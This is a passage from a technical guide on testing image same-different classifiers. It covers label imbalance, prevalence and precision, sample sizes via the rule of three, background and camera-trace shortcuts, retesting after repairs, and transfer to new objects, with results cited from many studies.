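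A constant answer is also an easy baseline to beat. Guo and colleagues tested a baseline that used only image similarity, computed from the visual features of a network called DINO, with no language model. Whole-image similarity with a single cut-off per source was right on 73.2% of pairs, about the same as the untrained Qwen2.5-VL. They acknowledge that this figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose each cut-off on the test questions. Even so, a score of 74% on these pairs is weak evidence that a model compares details.

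Four human annotators averaged 92.9%. The table is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, because Guo and colleagues still used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as their commercial reference models in October of that year.

Equal numbers of each label can also make a classifier that favors one label look acceptable. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) examines models that decide whether an image and a caption match. Two of them, BLIP-2 and FLAVA, scored 62 to 63% on balanced pairs from the SVO-Probes benchmark. On larger pools of candidate matches for that benchmark, they scored 54 to 57%, while always giving the same answer scored 48 to 51%. In these pools, BLIP-2 rejected 77 to 87% of the matches that people had verified as correct. The paper limits this finding to the four decision methods it tested.

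### Imbalance inside groups

Labels can be balanced overall and still be predictable without comparing the objects. Suppose two warehouse cameras each supply 1,000 package images, and the correct label is "same" for 90% of camera A's images and 10% of camera B's. Half of all images are labelled "same", so the constant-answer baseline is 50%. A classifier that recognises the camera, perhaps from the colour of the light, can answer "same" for A and "different" for B.

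| Score | Camera-based classifier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.90 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% |

The problem is visible only in the last row. The classifier is wrong on every "different" image from camera A and every "same" image from camera B. The tester can fix this by balancing the labels within each camera, which lowers this classifier's accuracy to 50%. The tester can do the same for every other property on the list of things that may vary. TWIN has this problem because its generated pictures appear only in non-matching pairs, and balancing each batch by label does not change that.

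Rayeed and colleagues built such an imbalance on purpose. From each of five wildlife photograph collections, they made three sets of 1,000 pairs, all with equal numbers of "same" and "different" answers. In the easy set, they paired the most similar photographs of each animal, often taken seconds apart, and paired different animals that looked nothing alike. In the hard set, they paired the least similar photographs of each animal, and paired different animals that looked most alike. A classifier that answers "same" whenever two photographs look alike does very well on the easy set and scores below 50% on the hard set.

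On photographs of Grevy's zebras, the 18 models averaged a *d′* of 1.35 on easy pairs and 0.39 on random pairs. On hard pairs, Rayeed and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 had a negative *d′*, meaning they answered "same" more often for pairs showing different animals than for pairs showing the same animal. MegaDescriptor, a network built to recognise individual animals, also failed on the hard pairs, with a *d′* of −0.97.

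A model with no useful information would score near zero, so negative scores suggest that the models relied on a cue the researchers had inverted. The models may still have used stripes and spots but given more weight to general resemblance, and the hard photographs of a single animal may not show the same markings clearly. Testing only on the easy set would not have revealed the problem, even though its labels were balanced.

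### How common the positives are in use

Balanced test images are good for finding out whether a classifier can do the comparison, but they can give a misleading idea of how it will behave in use. Precision is the share of the images labelled positive that really are positive:

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The precision of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity depends on the share of test images that are positive. In a test of 10,000 images, half of them positive, it correctly flags 4,500 positives and wrongly flags 500 negatives, so its precision is 90%. If only 1% of the images are positive, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 positives but wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is 90/1,080, or about 8%.

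The classifier has the same accuracy (90%), balanced accuracy and AUROC in both cases. A classifier that always answers "negative" would have 99% accuracy at the lower prevalence. To reach 90% precision there without losing sensitivity, the original classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9%, so its false alarms would have to fall to roughly a hundredth of their current rate.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scores for image analysis, warns that AUROC neglects precision when labels are uneven. It suggests also reporting average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs and is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A random classifier's average precision equals the proportion of positives in the data, so the score is hard to compare between data sets. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues,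 2024) disputes the common belief that AUPRC is generally better for uneven labels, and shows that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common, at the expense of other groups.

The most direct solution is to measure sensitivity and specificity on a balanced set of images, then calculate precision for the prevalence expected in use. This works only if the positives and negatives in the test resemble those the classifier will be used on. If prevalence differs between sites, as it does between hospitals, each site needs its own calculation.

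### How many test images

A classifier that makes no errors on a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if a classifier makes no errors in *n* cases, we can say at 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*.

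Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and stresses that seeing no events does not prove there is no risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age range.

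To claim an error rate below 1%, a tester therefore needs 300 cases without an error in each group that the claim covers. Two labels and two cameras make four groups, so the test needs 1,200 images. Supporting a claim of 99.9% specificity, the figure in the earlier calculation, would take about 3,000 negative images without a false alarm.

The claim can still be made after one error, but it then requires about 475 cases, or about 630 after two errors. The tester should fix the number of cases in advance. Adding images after each error until the result looks acceptable makes the 95% figure invalid. So does testing many groups and reporting only the successes. If 20 groups each have a true error rate of 1%, about one of them will get through 300 cases without an error by luck.

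The cases must also be independent, which is harder to arrange for comparisons than for single objects. Three hundred photographs of the same box are closer to one case than to 300. Fifty objects make 1,225 different pairs, but if the classifier misreads one object, it can get all 49 pairs containing that object wrong. Counting the separate objects or boxes gives a more cautious estimate of the number of independent cases than counting the pairs.

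A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. Marsili and colleagues' four human annotators made no errors on the shop products, but they answered only 20 questions from that source. If all four saw the same 20, then by the rule of three their error rate on new questions of that kind could still be as high as about 15%.

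## Testing whether the classifier uses the background

A classifier can score well on a large test set with balanced labels by using background statistics, meaning properties of the image other than the identities of the compared objects. In the package images, these could be the belt, the lighting or the camera. A tester can check for their influence by removing the objects, replacing the background, building images in which the background predicts a different label than the rule gives, or varying several cues at once.

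### The Waterbirds example

Waterbirds is the most widely used test for background shortcuts. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a picture of land or water, and the classifier must decide whether it is a waterbird or a landbird. This is not a comparison task, but the arithmetic is simple and carries over. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each group:

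| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It is also right on 95.0% of each kind of bird, so balanced accuracy doesn't reveal that it ignores the bird. But it is wrong on all 240 birds with the unusual background, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

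In the test images, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the same rule scores 50%. Many researchers weight the four groups by their share of the training set, which brings the score back to 95.0%. Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy instead.

The standard network, a ResNet-50, scored 93.6% overall and 74.9% in its worst group, so it must have used the bird in most images rather than following the background rule. A second network, trained without the 240 unusual images, scored 68.4% overall and 33.4% in its worst group. If this second network got nearly all the usual combinations right, it got only about 37% of the unusual ones right.

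A network may use the background even though the bird is always the better guide. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer an explanation based on learning speed. In a simplified theory of training, the remaining error along each pattern in the data shrinks as e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is training time, *η* is the step size and *λ* measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. Patterns shared by large clusters of training images have a larger *λ*. If the background's *λ* is ten times the bird's, then when the error along the background pattern has fallen to 1%, the error along the bird pattern is still 63%. Lim and colleagues prove their results only for linear networks, but their experiments with a ResNet-18 are consistent with them.

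A model can also fail on Waterbirds without being trained on it. Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP scored 31.5% in its worst group. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and much lower without that instruction.

### Removing the objects

One test is to train a new model on images without their objects. This partial-input baseline shows whether the data contain a leak. The published case closest to a comparison task uses a similar method.

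In kinship verification, a classifier receives two cropped face images and decides whether the people are related. Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, suspected that the related pairs often came from a single photograph. They trained a convolutional network on a large set of faces to decide only whether two faces came from the same photograph, then counted a pair as related if the network decided that they did. On five public benchmarks, this method nearly matched the best published methods, and it was over 90% accurate on one benchmark.

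Suppose the network only detected whether a pair came from one photograph. Let *s* be the share of related pairs that do and *u* the share of unrelated pairs that do. If the benchmark has equally many related and unrelated pairs, a perfect detector scores (1 + *s* − *u*)/2. To reach 90%, *s* must exceed *u* by at least 80 percentage points, so at least four in five related pairs would have to come from one photograph. The true share could be lower if the network also learned some family resemblance, which is possible because people photographed together are often related.

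Dawson and colleagues conclude that existing kinship models probably explain little of kinship. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which shows only that those models could have used the cue. Still, an article in Communications of the ACM quotes a kinship researcher who accepted that the problem had biased their own algorithm. The article also describes a newer data set, Families in the Wild, as free of the group-photo problem.

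The kinship case also shows that a shortcut can be a comparison. A network presumably compares the lighting, colour or sharpness of two crops to tell whether they come from one photograph. Its comparison stage may work well but compare the wrong properties.

The other way to use images without objects is to give them to the classifier under test. If its answers still depend on the background, it has learned what the background predicts. This test can overstate how much the classifier uses the background when objects are visible, because a classifier that must answer without them will use whatever remains in the image.

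In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object's class in training. The textures are a surface pattern, not scenery, but the same reasoning applies to backgrounds. They then fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of existing networks. When the texture matched the class in 75% of training images, the classifiers predicted the class that matched the texture on 48.0% of images in which the object was barely visible, and on 29.3% of images in which the object was visible but belonged to a different class.

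Removing the background texture but keeping the objects can show whether a classifier learned anything about the objects, even if it fails when texture and object disagree. Classifiers trained on images in which the two always matched were right on 11.4% of images in which they disagreed and 35.6% of images without the texture, compared with 10% by chance. The classifiers had therefore learned something about the objects, but the texture usually overrode it.

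### Replacing the background

A replacement test changes the background and keeps the objects the same. The correct answer to a same-different question therefore stays the same, so whenever the classifier's answer changes, it is wrong on one of the two images. Frequent changes in the answer show that the background affects it, but not how. The classifier may treat the old background as evidence, or the new one may make the objects harder to recognise.

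The bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026) separates these effects with two kinds of replacement. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of *N* backgrounds, so that the background alone predicted the digit in training. One test reassigned these backgrounds to other digits, and the other used photographs absent from training. With *N* = 4, an ensemble of eight small networks correctly classified 42.1% of images with reassigned backgrounds and 67.6% of images with new ones.

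New backgrounds remove the misleading cue but may cause other errors, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But testing only with new backgrounds would probably have underestimated how much the network relied on the shortcut. As a control, Hidayat also trained a network on digits without backgrounds. It reached about 94%, so the digits were legible.

When training used very few backgrounds per digit, the networks followed the background almost every time. A single small network passed 90% on the reassigned backgrounds at *N* = 32, but one with nearly three times as many parameters needed *N* = 64. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds.

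### Conflict images and the follow rate

A conflict image is one for which the suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The follow rate is the share of conflict images on which the classifier gives the shortcut's answer.

Park and colleagues trained a small network to name one of four shapes, each usually drawn with its own texture. The network was right on 89.4% of images with the usual pairing but only 5.6% of conflict images, where guessing would give 25%. Its follow rate was 87.9%. The network had learned texture, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

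Low accuracy on conflict images does not prove that a classifier uses the background. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, the texture matched the object in only 10% of training images, so with ten classes it was useless as a cue. The networks were right on just 30.5% of conflict images, but their follow rate was 6.8%, slightly below the 7.7% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. These networks were bad at recognising the objects, and nothing suggests that they used the texture.

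With only two labels, every wrong answer on a conflict image is the one the shortcut gives, so the follow rate is 100% minus the accuracy and adds no information. A classifier that guesses "same" or "different" at random has a follow rate of 50%, so the tester also needs agreement images, made in the same way, in which the background and the rule give the same answer.

Suppose the background decides the answer on a share *b* of images, the rule decides on a share *r*, and the classifier guesses on the rest. If *a* is its accuracy on agreement images and *c* its accuracy on conflict images, then:

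*a* − *c* = *b*

*a* + *c* − 1 = *r*

A classifier with *c* = 50% is guessing if it also scores 50% on agreement images, because *b* and *r* are then both zero. If it scores 100% on agreement images, *b* and *r* are both 50%, so the background decides half of its answers. These estimates are rough because real classifiers weigh cues against each other instead of switching between them. Both sets of images should contain equal numbers of "same" and "different" labels, or a preference for one answer could look like background use.

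The tester must also check that every conflict image contains a conflict. Hidayat reports that, with eight backgrounds per digit, combining eight networks raised accuracy on the reassigned backgrounds from 71.3% to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. But 88.4% and 16.3% add up to 104.7%, which is impossible if the digit and the background always disagree. At least 4.7% of the images must have kept a background that matched their digit, probably because randomly reshuffling ten sets of backgrounds leaves one set in place on average. The improvement is probably real, but the follow rates would be different on conflict images alone.

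A low follow rate does not rule out background use either. Hidayat points out that a network can use the background without giving the answer associated with it. For example, a misleading belt might make a package classifier less confident in "same" without changing its answer.

For the packages, suppose most "same" boxes in training travelled on a grey belt and most "different" boxes on a green one. The conflict images then show matching symbols on a green belt and non-matching symbols on a grey one. If the two objects come in separate images, as in kinship tests, the classifier may also be comparing the two backgrounds. The conflict pairs are then relatives whose images come from different photographs and strangers whose images come from the same photograph.

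### Traces of the camera

Some background cues are invisible. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint patterns in the pixels, which can predict the label if images with different labels tend to come from different cameras.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They defined 22 settings of JPEG compression (the usual way of shrinking image files) and assigned one to each class at random. They compressed a chosen share of each class's training images with that setting and the rest with random ones. As the share rose, networks trained on the images became less accurate on the original test photographs but more accurate on test photographs compressed in the same class-dependent way. An in-distribution test would therefore have shown improvement while object recognition got worse.

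Natural image collections also contain links between topic and camera settings. In a large set of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained networks on three subsets of equal size, in which the link was strong, natural or weak. The networks trained on the subset with the strong link were the most easily misled by camera settings.

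They measured this with a matching task. Given a picture taken with one type of camera, such as a smartphone, a network had to find a matching picture taken with another type. The wrong candidates came either from the same type of camera as the first picture or from a different type. A network that matches by content should do equally well in both cases, so the gap between the two success rates shows how much the camera type affects the matching. A tester can do the same with two warehouse cameras by taking pairs of photos of matching and non-matching boxes, some pairs with a single camera and others with one photo from each.

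Camera traces could also matter for TWIN, the set of product pairs in which generated pictures appear only in non-matching pairs. According to Stojnić and colleagues, sensitivity to pixel-level traces partly explains why some vision networks are good at detecting generated images. A model built on such a network could label a pair as non-matching because it detects a generated picture, without comparing the products.

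### Varying several cues at once

Testing one cue at a time can miss most of the problem. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting a car into the middle of each scene and a second object beside it. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. In training, 95% of urban cars appear in an urban scene and, independently, 95% appear beside an urban object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates in country scenes, such as forest roads, and beside country objects, such as cows. The two cues, scene and object, both match the car's type in 90.25% of images. Neither matches in 0.25%, which is ten of the 4,000 images of each type.

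An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on test images with the same proportions of backgrounds and second objects as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower when only the second object was. When both were unusual, accuracy fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, a much larger drop than the two separate losses combined (about 27 points). The separate losses are smaller because when only one cue misleads, the other still supports the right answer.

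It is hard to predict which cues a network will prefer. Eulig and colleagues used DiagViB-6 to test this. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of its six properties, they trained a network to name one property on images where the two varied together, then tested it on combinations that broke this pattern. A ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other property but never used texture as a shortcut. Park and colleagues' small network, by contrast, relied almost completely on texture. Eulig and colleagues describe their ranking of properties as dependent on the data set.

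The strength of the link in the training data is also a poor guide to how well a classifier will do when the link is broken. When each shape always came with a particular colour in training, the ResNet-18 had zero accuracy at naming shapes in new combinations. With exceptions in 5% of the training images, its accuracy rose to 98%. Waterbirds also has about 5% exceptions, yet Roder and Schweighofer's standard network still misclassified a quarter of the images in its worst group.

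The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Two belts, two cameras and two kinds of lighting make eight combinations, or 16 groups when split by label. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% in every group would take 4,800 images, 300 per group, all classified correctly. A tester who can't collect that many could start with the groups in which all the cues mislead together, since a failure there shows that at least one of them matters.

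### What masking and pasting do to the image

Most of these tests need edited images, and the editing can affect the result. When a tester paints over an object to remove it, the painted patch may keep the object's outline. In a same-different task, two patches with the same outline reveal the answer. Covering every object with a rectangle of the same size avoids this.

The mask that separates an object from its surroundings is rarely exact. A mask that is too tight leaves pieces of the object in the background, while one that is too loose includes a rim of the old background with the object. Roder and Schweighofer measured the effect on their method, which uses edited images for training. A small network marks which patches of each image belong to the object, a second network fills the hole left by removing it, and the program pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Masks that were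 too tight made the resulting classifier much worse, while loose masks did little harm. A loose mask is also safer for a test in which the objects must disappear. It is less clear whether a loose mask is safer for conflict images, because the leftover rim contains the background cue that the tester wants to change.

The choice of filling method mattered less. In the same experiments, a dedicated image-filling network beat simple methods, such as scrambling the pixels, by only about two points of worst-group accuracy. Filling with a single fixed colour or with random noise gave the weakest results.

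Pasting can also create sharp edges, mismatched lighting and objects in implausible places, as Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge. It doesn't remove camera traces from the object, so a symbol cut from one camera's picture may still have that camera's compression pattern after being pasted onto a new background.

The best control is to edit every image in the same way and change only the background's category. ImageNet-9, a test that Li and colleagues use, compares objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Suppose a package classifier scores 95% on untouched photographs, 88% when the tester pastes the symbols onto another picture of the same belt, and 70% when the tester pastes them onto a picture of the misleading belt. The editing then accounts for seven points of the loss and the belt for 18. With real boxes, the tester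 can avoid editing by photographing each box on both belts.

### Retesting after a repair

A classifier that uses the background is usually retrained on data in which the background no longer predicts the label. Automated background swapping can create such data even if the original images contain no unusual backgrounds. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 Waterbirds images whose background didn't match the type of bird, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2%, after people had marked the bird in only 287 images.

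However, a repair that reduces a classifier's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues repaired the UrbanCars classifier by discarding training images until the groups were equal in size. They defined the groups by background, by second object or by both. The table gives accuracies calculated from their reported gaps. The last row shows their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, which trains separate final layers on images altered in different ways and combines them.

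| Training | Usual mix (%) | Unusual background (%) | Unusual object (%) | Both unusual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

After the first repair, the classifier's accuracy on the background test rose from 82.3% to 93.9%, but its accuracy beside unusual objects fell by 30 points. A tester who repeated only the background test might therefore approve the classifier. A tester who checked only the worst-group score would also have seen an improvement, because the lowest figure in the row rose from 28.4% to 56.2%.

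Balancing by both cues raises accuracy from 28.4% to 64.8% when both are unusual, but lowers it in the other three columns. The smallest groups contain ten images each, so cutting all eight groups to that size leaves about 80 of the 8,000 training images. Last Layer Ensemble does much better, but the designer has to know in advance which cues to alter.

General-purpose training methods can also reduce accuracy on unusual backgrounds. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, nearly tripled the accuracy drop caused by unusual backgrounds in UrbanCars, from 15.3 to 45.0 points. On Waterbirds without the exceptions, Roder and Schweighofer found that combining CutMix with two similar methods lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

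Li and colleagues report the same kind of trade-off on real photographs, but the evidence is weaker. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. It also raised accuracy on cartons, by 30 percentage points in their main comparison of repairs. After a repair aimed at backgrounds, this gain grew to 36 points, which Li and colleagues count as a stronger watermark shortcut. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. The overall loss of accuracy from the watermark was slightly smaller after the repair.

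Stojnić and colleagues found that training networks to ignore compression traces also made them less sensitive to other traces, including those of the camera. They note that this contradicts Li and colleagues' result, in which reducing reliance on one cue increased reliance on another. A possible reason is that all of these traces are fine pixel patterns, so one repair can reduce reliance on them together, whereas a street and a fire hydrant have little in common. Since a repair may reduce, increase or not change the classifier's reliance on other cues, the tester has to repeat every test afterward, including the ones the classifier passed before.

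A classifier also needs a full retest after further training. Park and colleagues first trained networks on images whose textures did not help predict the label, which kept the follow rate at 6.8%. The rate rose to 82.7% after one pass through images in which texture was highly predictive, and to 100% after 48 passes. An operator who updates a repaired classifier with ordinary warehouse images could undo the repair in the same way.

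### When the background is legitimate evidence

Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so one can argue that a good classifier should use the background. If a bird in a Waterbirds training image is too blurred to identify, water behind it raises the chance that it is a waterbird from 23% to 85%. A classifier that ignored the water would make more mistakes on such images. Eulig and colleagues raise a related objection to the common fix of randomly changing a property such as colour during training until the network stops responding to it. The network then loses information it may need for unfamiliar images. They would prefer a network that represents each property explicitly.

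Whether background evidence is legitimate depends partly on whether the link between background and label will last, and partly on what the user wants to know. Relatives appear together in photographs more often than strangers, but this doesn't help someone who has two separately taken portraits and wants to know whether the faces show a family resemblance. In the warehouse, staff might send suspicious boxes down the green belt. A classifier that answers "different" for the green belt would then often be right, but its answers would only reflect the staff's suspicion, when it was meant to check the symbols independently. Hospital and scanner marks raise the same problem in medical images.

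For most comparison tasks, the written rule names only a relation between the objects, so the classifier should not use the background. If the designer wants it to use the background, the rule should say so. Even then, the tester should report accuracy on conflict images separately, because it indicates how the classifier would perform if staff started using the belts differently.

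## Testing whether the comparison carries over to new objects

A classifier can ignore the background and still fail when the objects are new. It may have memorised which training objects match, or it may compare objects by a property, such as colour, that doesn't help with new ones. To check for this failure, the tester uses new objects and keeps the rule the same.

### Four kinds of change

The table lists four tests for the package classifier.

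| Change | Package example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New positions of known objects | The training symbols, further apart or one above the other | Memorised images or arrangements |
| New objects of a known kind | Hazard symbols that never appeared in training | A memorised list of which symbols match |
| New combinations of known properties | A red skull, when every skull in training was black | Comparing colour instead of type |
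| New kinds of object | Handwritten letters | A comparison that depends on the look of hazard symbols |

Each test needs images with both labels. In the colour test, a red skull beside a red flame should get "different", and a red flame beside a black flame should get "same".

To make a symbol new, the tester has to remove it from every training image. Removing only some pairs can leak the label. For example, if no training image contains two flames, every image with a flame is labeled "different", and the classifier can learn that a flame means "different".

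Six symbols are too few for a good test of new objects. Holding out two of them gives only two matching combinations and one non-matching combination. Other pictograms in the same style would provide more combinations.

All four tests are worth running, because a classifier can pass a test that looks hard and fail one that looks easy. For example, ESBN, a network described below, handled 13 new kinds of shape perfectly when every shape was centred, but it could not learn the task at all when the shapes' positions varied.

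### The dispute over same-different tasks

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from a dispute about whether ordinary neural networks can learn same-different tasks. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, used the synthetic visual reasoning test (SVRT), Fleuret and colleagues' 2011 set of 23 problems with simple outline shapes. Some involve judging whether shapes are identical, and others involve judging position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

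Ricci and colleagues trained nine small convolutional networks on each problem and kept the best result. The networks did worse on the same-different problems than on the position problems. The hardest problem was to decide whether one shape is a mirror image of the other. The best network was still near chance on it after a million training images, whereas people had needed about six examples.

The SVRT problems differ in their images as well as their rules, so Ricci and colleagues also built a parametric version, PSVRT, that uses the same images for two tasks. Each image contains small square patterns of black and white pixels. One task asks whether two patterns are identical, and the other asks whether they lie side by side or one above the other. The network always learned the position task quickly. On the same-different task, accuracy stayed at chance in more than half of the ten training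 runs when the images were more than 60 pixels wide. Making the patterns larger did not make the network fail more often.

Larger patterns were no harder to learn, which suggests that the network had not memorised individual patterns, because a 4×4 pattern has 65,536 versions and a 7×7 pattern has more than 500 trillion. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learned filters that subtract one region of the image from another, with a separate filter for each arrangement of the two patterns. Such a network would need more filters for larger images, because the number of possible offsets between two 4×4 patterns rises from about 2,800 in a 30-pixel image to about 125,000 in a 180-pixel image. It could compare patterns it had never seen and still fail when they appeared at an unfamiliar offset. PSVRT did not test this directly, because it measured how easily the network learned, not how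 it handled arrangements missing from training.

Funke and colleagues then showed that not all convolutional networks had this weakness. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs and trained it further on 28,000 images per SVRT problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. With only 1,000 images, it was still worse at the same-different problems than at the position problems. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from that difference, since people bring a lifetime of visual experience to such tasks. They also note that their result might not hold for other sets of images.

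At least one SVRT problem may have a shortcut. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets of three depths from scratch and grouped the problems by how much data and depth the networks needed. One problem requires judging whether four shapes are identical, yet it was grouped with the problems about position. The researchers suspect that the networks recognised the overall layout, because four identical shapes form a symmetrical square and four different ones look more like a trapezoid. They did not test this, but images of identical shapes in an irregular layout could show whether they are right.

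SVRT draws new random shapes for every image, so a high score shows that the comparison works on new objects of a known kind, but not whether it works on shapes that look different. Puebla and Bowers tested this in 2022 and summarised the result in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). Convolutional networks that had learned the basic SVRT same-different problem tended to be right on shapes that resembled the training shapes, such as irregular polygons, and wrong on others, such as arrows.

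*Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) reports results for a ResNet-50 that had first learned to classify photographs. It scored 99.0% on new shapes from the program that generated its training images, but averaged 68.9% on 13 other kinds of shape. It scored above 90% on only two of those kinds, irregular polygons and polygons with one side missing.

### Training on one kind of object and testing on three others

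Tartaglini and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether a better-prepared network could do this. They used four kinds of object: outline squiggles like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects on white. For each kind, they collected 1,600 objects and split them into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing, so no test object appeared in training. From each set they made 6,400 images, each with two objects placed at random on a white background. Half the images were "same" and half were "different".

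They trained each network five times with different random seeds and chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on validation objects of the same kind as the training objects. The table shows the median test accuracy, in per cent, of a CLIP-trained vision transformer. The last column gives the average for the three kinds of object that were not used in training.

| Training objects | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Other three kinds |
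|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

All four versions score at least 99.4% on new objects of the kind they trained on, so this test is too easy to separate them. Only the test on other kinds of object shows that training on squiggles produced a much more general comparison than training on coloured shapes.

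The network's earlier training also mattered. A transformer of the same design that had learned to classify photographs, without captions, scored 95.4% on new squiggles after training on squiggles, but averaged 61.3% on the other three kinds. When it started from random values, it scored only 51.7% even on squiggles. A ResNet-50 that started from random values also stayed at chance, although its training error fell to almost zero, so it had memorised its training images.

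Squiggles were not the best training material for every network. A CLIP-trained ResNet-50 averaged 88.9% on the other kinds after training on characters and 83.9% after training on squiggles.

The number of different training objects probably matters too. In a separate experiment with the transformer that had learned from photographs alone, Tartaglini and colleagues found that it needed at least 1,024 different squiggles, in at least 25,600 images, to transfer well. The main experiment used only a quarter as many images, which may explain the 61.3%.

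The tests are also limited because each test set has 6,400 images but only 100 objects. If the tester counts objects as the independent cases, then by the rule of three, a network with a perfect score could still mishandle up to about 3% of new objects.

The coloured shapes are also less new than the others. They come in only 16 outlines, so a test object nearly always has a familiar outline in a new combination with colour and texture. The 100% in that row is therefore stronger evidence that the comparison carries over to new combinations than that it carries over to new shapes.

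### The preference for colour and texture

How much a transformer relies on colour and texture rather than shape depends on its pretraining. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes classified 86% of pairs that shared only colour as "same", compared with 15% of pairs that shared only shape. Its accuracy was 92.9% on coloured shapes but 66.2% on greyscale versions.

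CLIP training reduced this preference but did not remove it. The CLIP-trained transformer answered "same" for just 12% of pairs that shared only colour, but it still did so for most pairs that shared both colour and texture.

Removing colour and texture from the training images changes what the network learns. In this experiment, the CLIP-trained transformer scored 56.0% on handwritten characters after training on coloured shapes, 63.5% after training on greyscale shapes, and 93.3% after training on flat grey silhouettes. Its accuracy on squiggles rose only from 50.0% to 55.6%. A tester who suspects that the package classifier compares print colour could retrain it on greyscale images and see whether it does better on new symbols.

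Tartaglini and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by training on squares of random noise, which have no shape, colour or texture in common. The CLIP-trained transformer learned to compare new noise squares with 95.3% accuracy and scored about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs, but it scored only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles.

They think it learned to compare a small region of each object, such as a few pixels in one corner. This works for objects with texture everywhere, but not for squiggles, which are mostly empty space. Coloured shapes and photographs are therefore a weak test of whether a network compares whole objects. A test should include some pairs of objects that are identical except in one small part.

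### The shifted cut-off

A badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" explains some of the low scores better than others, as the AUROC values show.

| Training objects | Test objects | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Squiggles | 55.3 | 0.93 |
| Coloured shapes | Characters | 55.4 | 0.91 |
| Coloured shapes | Squiggles | 50.0 | 0.62 |
| Photographs | Squiggles | 50.0 | 0.63 |

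If the network's scores for each label follow normal curves of equal width, the best cut-off gives an accuracy of about 83% at an AUROC of 0.91 and about 59% at an AUROC of 0.62. The network trained on coloured shapes therefore compared characters fairly well and mostly needed a new cut-off, but a new cut-off would have helped it very little with squiggles.

An accuracy of exactly 50.0% on balanced labels suggests that the network gave one answer for every pair of squiggles. That answer was probably "same", since all the squiggles are the same colour and have no texture.

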